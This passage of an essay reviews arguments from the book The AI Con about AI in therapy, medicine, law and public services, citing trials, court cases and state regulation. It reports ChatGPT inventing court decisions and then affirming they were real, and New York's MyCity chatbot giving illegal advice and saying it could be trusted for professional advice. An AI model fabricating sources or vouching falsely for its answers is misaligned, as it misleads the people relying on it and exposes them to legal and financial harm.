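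A trial with 106 users is too small to rule out rare but serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial of that size would have only about a 10 percent chance of including even one case, but the chatbot would harm about a thousand of every million people who used it. Dartmouth's researchers also monitored the conversations so they could step in, which few commercial services do for every user.

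Therabot's results suggest that synthetic text can help patients. They do not show that a chatbot can replace a therapist, because nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist for comparison.

### Exams, diagnoses and patients

Google announced in 2023 that Med-PaLM was the first AI system to exceed the pass mark on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Bender and Hanna discussed the claim with Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist, in *Med-PaLM or Facepalm?* (2023). Daneshjou said that exam scores do not track clinical skill even in human doctors. The symptoms and test results in an exam question all point to one answer, whereas a doctor has to gather information over time and often remains uncertain. Similar questions are also easy to find online, so they may have been in a model's training data. Google checked for this by looking for runs of 25 identical words,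 but Bender objected that replacing one word with a synonym could hide a copy.

Bender calls this a lack of construct validity, meaning that a test does not measure what its users think it measures. Besides using multiple-choice questions, Google had physicians compare written answers from Med-PaLM 2, the next version, with answers from doctors. Hanna reads the results as showing that the model included more inaccurate or irrelevant material, while the doctors left more out. Greg Corrado's remark about his own family's care is less damning than it sounds in the book. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the technology was not *yet* at that point, which is fair to say of an early product.

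Microsoft has since run a much harder test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that month, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians who could consult reference materials were right on 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

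This answers several of Daneshjou's points, because the system had to decide what to ask and had no list of options to choose from. Bender said in 2023 that answering an exam question only requires a language model to extrude text matching one of the choices. That explanation cannot account for a system that orders tests and then names the disease more than twice as often as the doctors.

Raju complains that Bender and Hanna trivialize real advances, and here he has a point. He cites language models themselves and the protein-folding problem, on which researchers using AI made such progress that they shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He finds it inexplicable that the book's discussion of science leaves out the protein-folding work. Neither example comes from the clinic, but Microsoft's results support his complaint in medicine too, which the book treats as a prime example of hype.

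In a simulated case, however, the system gets an accurate answer to every question. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when ordinary people provide the information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), they gave 1,298 adults in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

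The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and did no better than the control group at either task. Some users left out important symptoms. Others received the right suggestion among several wrong ones and did not pick it.

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a user forgets to mention. The participants were also acting out symptoms they did not have. Still, the gap between 94.9 and 34.5 percent is direct evidence for one part of the objection, that a system's score does not show what will happen when patients use it. The suggestion that high scores merely reflect an easy kind of exam no longer holds. Neither the Oxford trial nor Microsoft's study measured whether anyone's health improved.

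### Invented precedents

There has been a similar argument about exams in law. In *Don't Be A Lawyer, ChatGPT*, Bender and Hanna (2023) talked to Kendra Albert, an attorney then teaching at Harvard, about a study of an OpenAI model that had failed the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. Albert fully expected a later model to pass, because the exam mostly tests memorized general rules. It hardly tests negotiation or mediation, which take up much of many lawyers' time. Within two weeks, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam.

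In the same month a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was relying on ChatGPT for a real case. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. ChatGPT gave Schwartz court decisions that did not exist and, when he asked, confirmed that they were real. After the airline's lawyers could not find them, Schwartz and a colleague submitted supposed texts of the decisions, which also came from ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm a total of $5,000. He wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but faulted them for standing by the decisions after others had questioned them.

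People continued to submit material invented by AI to courts after the fine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with such material. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and has kept growing. It includes only cases that were caught, so it can't show what share of filings contain fabrications. Schwartz had a license to protect and a judge could fine him, which fits Bender's point that professionals are accountable in a way that chatbots are not. Many of the entries involve people representing themselves, who have nobody else to hold responsible and may lose their case.

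Specialized legal tools search real documents before generating an answer, which reduces but does not eliminate fabrication. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that leading products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of test questions. Later in 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal products with lawyers on research questions. The AI tools scored 74 to 78 percent overall and the lawyers 69 percent. The two studies used different products and scoring, so their results do not show a trend. But given Vals AI's result, it is no longer safe to assume that AI tools are worse than lawyers at legal research, though research is only part of what a client needs.

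### Official decisions and advice

Errors are harder to catch when nobody involved can check the output. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, a 2023 article on the news site Rest of World, describes a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US court had denied because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had said that she went through one event alone, but the translation software had changed "I" to "we". Neither she nor the court could check the translation, so the error looked like a lie. Even if the software's makers had disclosed its accuracy, as Bender asks, neither side could have learned from an average figure that this sentence was wrong.

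In October 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to give business owners reliable information from more than 2,000 city web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that the chatbot told owners they could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal, and the third nearly always is. Workers and tenants, who might never have used the chatbot, were the most likely to suffer from these answers.

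Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot running and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

The city has since abandoned MyCity, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI*. It still runs an older chatbot for questions about after-school and family programs. This chatbot receives about 2,100 requests a day and gives preset answers, so city staff can check each one before the public sees it.

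## What the authors propose instead

Bender and Hanna's main alternative to automating an overstretched service is to pay for enough people to run it. Co-liberative Computing summarizes chapter 4 as arguing that social problems need human support and investment. This remedy follows most directly from their argument, but few readers can act on it. The manager of a benefits office, for example, does not set its budget. Chapter 7, "Do You Believe in Hope After Hype?", offers such readers more, including questions to ask about a product, rules to campaign for, and ways to say no.

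### Questions for a county office

Bender told Hendrix that anybody can ask these questions without knowing how a system works, and that a missing answer is a strong reason to reject the system. The first questions are what goes into the system, what comes out, and whether the input could sensibly lead to the output. A recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, even if the software makes mistakes, but a photograph of a face isn't enough to identify a criminal, because "criminal" is a social category that no facial feature could reveal. Researchers at Harrisburg University nevertheless claimed in 2020 to have identified criminals from photographs of faces with 80 percent accuracy.

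The Yak Occidental's blog post *Best Of Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna's "The AI Con"* reproduces most of the list from the book. Mulvihill's *CBR* review of chapter 7 (2026) adds the question about evaluation. Suppose a county office is considering a chatbot for people who claim food aid. The vendor would connect a language model to the county's web pages.

| Question | What the county finds |
|---|---|
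| What goes in, and what comes out? | The claimant's typed question and the county's web pages go in, and a written answer comes out |
| Does the output follow from the input? | Yes for "Which form do I need?", but not for "Will I lose money if I work extra shifts?", because the chatbot cannot see the case file |
| Does the vendor describe it as human? | The brochure calls it a "digital caseworker" |
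| How did the vendor evaluate it? | It answered 475 of 500 test questions correctly |
| Who benefits? | The county, which could employ fewer phone staff, and claimants who get a correct answer at night |
| Who is harmed, and what recourse do they have? | Claimants who follow a wrong answer and end up owing money; the contract gives them no recourse |
| How did the vendor build it, and with whose labor and data? | The vendor will not say |

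Bender's follow-up question, whether the evaluation matches the intended use, can show the county that a good test result is misleading. Suppose the chatbot correctly answered 445 of 450 test questions about forms and opening hours, but only 30 of 50 about people's own circumstances. If half of real claimants' questions are about their own circumstances, the chatbot will give about 206 wrong answers in every 1,000, compared with the 50 expected from the vendor's figure.

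Given these answers, Bender would tell the county not to buy. The county could still use software for the part that passes, such as a search box that takes claimants to the right page, and send questions about individual cases to a caseworker.

The county would also have to decide who is responsible for mistakes. According to Co-liberative Computing, Bender and Hanna insist that humans remain responsible for decisions. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that they also want people to be able to correct automated decisions without delay. The county could therefore keep a record of every conversation and name an official who can cancel a debt that a wrong answer caused. The official would need real authority, which the doctors reviewing UnitedHealth's denials apparently lacked.

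### Bargaining and refusal

Hanna sees union contracts as another way to control automation. She told GeekWire that some unions have won the right to be informed about synthetic media, refuse to work with it, and decide where their employer uses it. The best-known example is the Writers Guild of America, which struck for 148 days in 2023, and she also mentions National Nurses United. A Pennsylvania union for public service workers has set up a technology committee and negotiated contract language on generative AI. Bender concludes that laws protecting the right to organize are an important kind of AI regulation.

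This makes sense for services because caseworkers and nurses often see errors before managers do, and a contract can protect them when they object. But workers' interests sometimes differ from their clients'. A union might oppose a tool that shortens the queue if it also threatens jobs.

The computer scientist Marc Schroeder is sympathetic to the book but thinks it should have gone further. In his review, *The AI Con by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna*, published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, he praises chapter 7's comprehensive list of policies, which includes support for libraries. He objects that unions get "only glancing attention" apart from the Hollywood strikes. He argues that because governments favor adopting AI, exposing hype will not make them pass these policies unless a stronger labor movement pushes them to.

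Bender and Hanna also recommend "strategic refusal", declining to use a system or to supply data for it. They write that anyone in a position to resist should do so. That condition matters in social services because, while a doctor can decline to use a chatbot and a county can decline a contract, a claimant who refuses the only way to apply for food aid may go hungry. For people who depend on a service, refusal works mainly when somebody with more power refuses on their behalf, or when the agency has to offer a human alternative.

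### Licensed therapists and unlicensed chatbots

The book identifies a gap in American regulation. States license human therapists, who can lose their licenses if they harm a client. Chatbots have no such license, and in a passage on Goodreads, Bender and Hanna write that therapy chatbots did not need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval required for drugs and medical devices.

According to Mulvihill, Chapter 7 proposes three principles for governments: enforce existing laws without exempting AI, set bright-line rules against unacceptable uses, and make companies prove that their products are not harmful. These closely match the principles in the AI Now Institute's 2023 policy framework, *Zero Trust AI Governance*. The lawsuit over nH Predict shows how existing law can apply to AI, since the two surviving claims rest on ordinary duties in an insurance contract.

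Several states have since set bright-line rules for therapy. *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (Marketplace, 2025) reports that an Illinois law passed in August 2025 stops chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness or advertising that they do. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that licensed therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients therapeutically. They may use it to draft a treatment plan only if they review and approve the result. The state's licensing department can fine violators after a hearing.

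Nevada had already barred companies from offering AI programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. Five more states followed in 2026, including Maine and Colorado, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Colorado's law took effect on August 12. These bans mostly rely on the states' power to license professionals, and extend existing licensing rules to AI.

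Other states regulate what chatbots disclose or how they respond in a crisis. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and their operators protect users' data. Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map* (2026) reports that New York requires operators to detect users who may harm themselves. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and extra protections for minors. Had that law been in force in Belgium at the time, it would have covered the kind of app Pierre used, which was never sold as therapy.

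The FDA has moved more slowly. In November 2025 it asked an advisory committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for people with major depression. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that members were reluctant to recommend it for higher-risk patients, including children, without a clinician's oversight. When staff raised the case of depressed children, the committee was silent. According to Law360, its chair said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

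In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app company, counted 1,614 authorizations on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in September, none of them for a generative product that treats a mental health condition.

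Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), an article on a digital health site, says the federal government is letting medical AI reach patients first and be proven safe later. If that is right, it reverses the order Bender and Hanna want.

The book's description is now out of date for several states but still largely accurate for federal approval. Part of the problem is how the FDA defines a device. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines a digital mental health device as a product *intended* to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. A chatbot sold for general conversation may fall outside this definition even if many customers use it as a therapist. State bans on advertising therapy have the same weakness, but crisis rules can apply whatever the company says its product is for.

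### When the alternative is no help

These rules do not provide therapists, so if a state bans a chatbot and funds nothing in its place, some of the people who used it may be left without help. This is the most serious objection to Bender and Hanna's position, and *The AI Con* quotes a forceful version of it.

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said he was in a rush for ethical as well as commercial reasons. He argued that while people in Seattle comfortably debated fairness, others were dying in cars and hospitals or going without proper legal representation. Caution also harms people, though they are harder to see than those harmed by a faulty product.

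Bender and Hanna reply that the years since have brought no miraculous improvement in road safety, health or the treatment of migrants. They point to the use of AI as a pretext for surveillance and deportation, and to hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, at least seventeen of them fatal. This is a fair answer to anyone who promised quick results, but it does not show that delaying a tool that works is harmless. Etzioni also assumes, however, that the tool will help. If nobody knows whether it does, urgency is a reason to test it quickly rather than to release it untested.

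The need for mental health care and legal help is clear. Harvard Gazette's *Is a chatbot therapist better than nothing?* cites a World Health Organization estimate that more than a billion people have a mental health condition. In the United States, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income people got too little or no legal help with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems.

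Many people have already turned to chatbots. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 13.1 percent had used chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, which corresponds to about 5.4 million young Americans. More than 90 percent of them found the advice helpful, though this does not show whether they got better or could have seen a therapist instead. There is less evidence about legal help, but Charlotin's database shows that some people without lawyers use chatbots in court. The researcher Stevie Chancellor said on the podcast *Computer Says Maybe* that a language model cannot replace a therapeutic relationship, but that people often have no other choice.

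The Therabot trial supports the objection best because its control group was on a waiting list, as Xi (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*. That is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise wait. In medicine, though, people without a doctor can often use a search engine, and chatbot users in the Oxford trial did no better than the control group. In law, bad advice can be worse than none if it leads someone to miss a deadline or give up a valid claim.

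Lawson bases the objection on his own experience. He spent two years teaching a crowded middle school class in McDowell County, West Virginia, one of the poorest places in the state, and believes that AI would have made him a more effective teacher. He also thinks it could have improved his comments on essays when he was a college teaching assistant, and left him more time to talk to students. The tools he describes did not exist at the time, so his account is not evidence that they improve learning. Both of his examples also involve a teacher using AI, while Bender and Hanna fear that a school with the same software would hire fewer teachers or give each one more students.

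Bender and Hanna's general reply to the objection reflects the same fear and follows from their argument about austerity. They argue that once an agency can point to a chatbot, it feels less pressure to pay for human help. This is a plausible account of how budgets work, but it is hard on someone who needs help tonight, because going without the chatbot will not by itself get them a therapist.

The two positions conflict less if we separate the individual's choice from the institution's. A person with no therapist can reasonably try a chatbot, knowing its risks, and a health department can still refuse to count that chatbot as mental health care when it sets its budget. A legislature could make that refusal binding by letting agencies buy a chatbot only if they keep their existing staff.

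Researchers could measure whether chatbots displace funding. NEDA's plan to close its helpline and move to Tessa is one case, and it does not show how often this happens. A better test would track spending, staffing and waiting times in agencies that adopt chatbots and in similar agencies that do not. Suppose both groups start with 100 caseworkers per agency, and after three years the adopters have 85 and the others 95. That would support Bender and Hanna, provided that the adopters were not already heading for deeper cuts. To rule that out, researchers would need to check that staffing in the two groups had followed the same path beforehand. If staffing stayed level and waits fell, the evidence would favor Lawson.

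### Doctors' notes

Some automation does not replace the professional. Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, suggested that automatic transcription of doctors' notes may help both doctors and patients. This fits the authors' test, since Bender uses transcription as her example of a sensible match between input and output. Illinois and Nevada also let therapists use AI for administrative work such as transcription, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

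However, the "ambient scribes" that doctors now use do more than transcribe. They record the conversation with the patient, and a language model then turns the transcript into a medical note. The model has to select what to include, so these products combine transcription, which Bender accepts, with a kind of automation that she rejects.

Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two such tools in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomized trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. One tool, Nabla, cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group, which would save about 11 minutes for a doctor who writes notes for two hours a day. The other, Microsoft's DAX, made no significant difference. Doctors using either tool showed signs of reduced burnout, but they reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant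 errors.

Some errors start in the transcript. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of the recordings they tested. It did so more often when speakers paused for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia tend to do. The Associated Press reported that year that Nabla had built its tool on Whisper and deleted the original audio, citing data safety. A doctor who reads the note soon after the visit can catch an invented sentence from memory, but months later neither the doctor nor the patient could check it against the recording.
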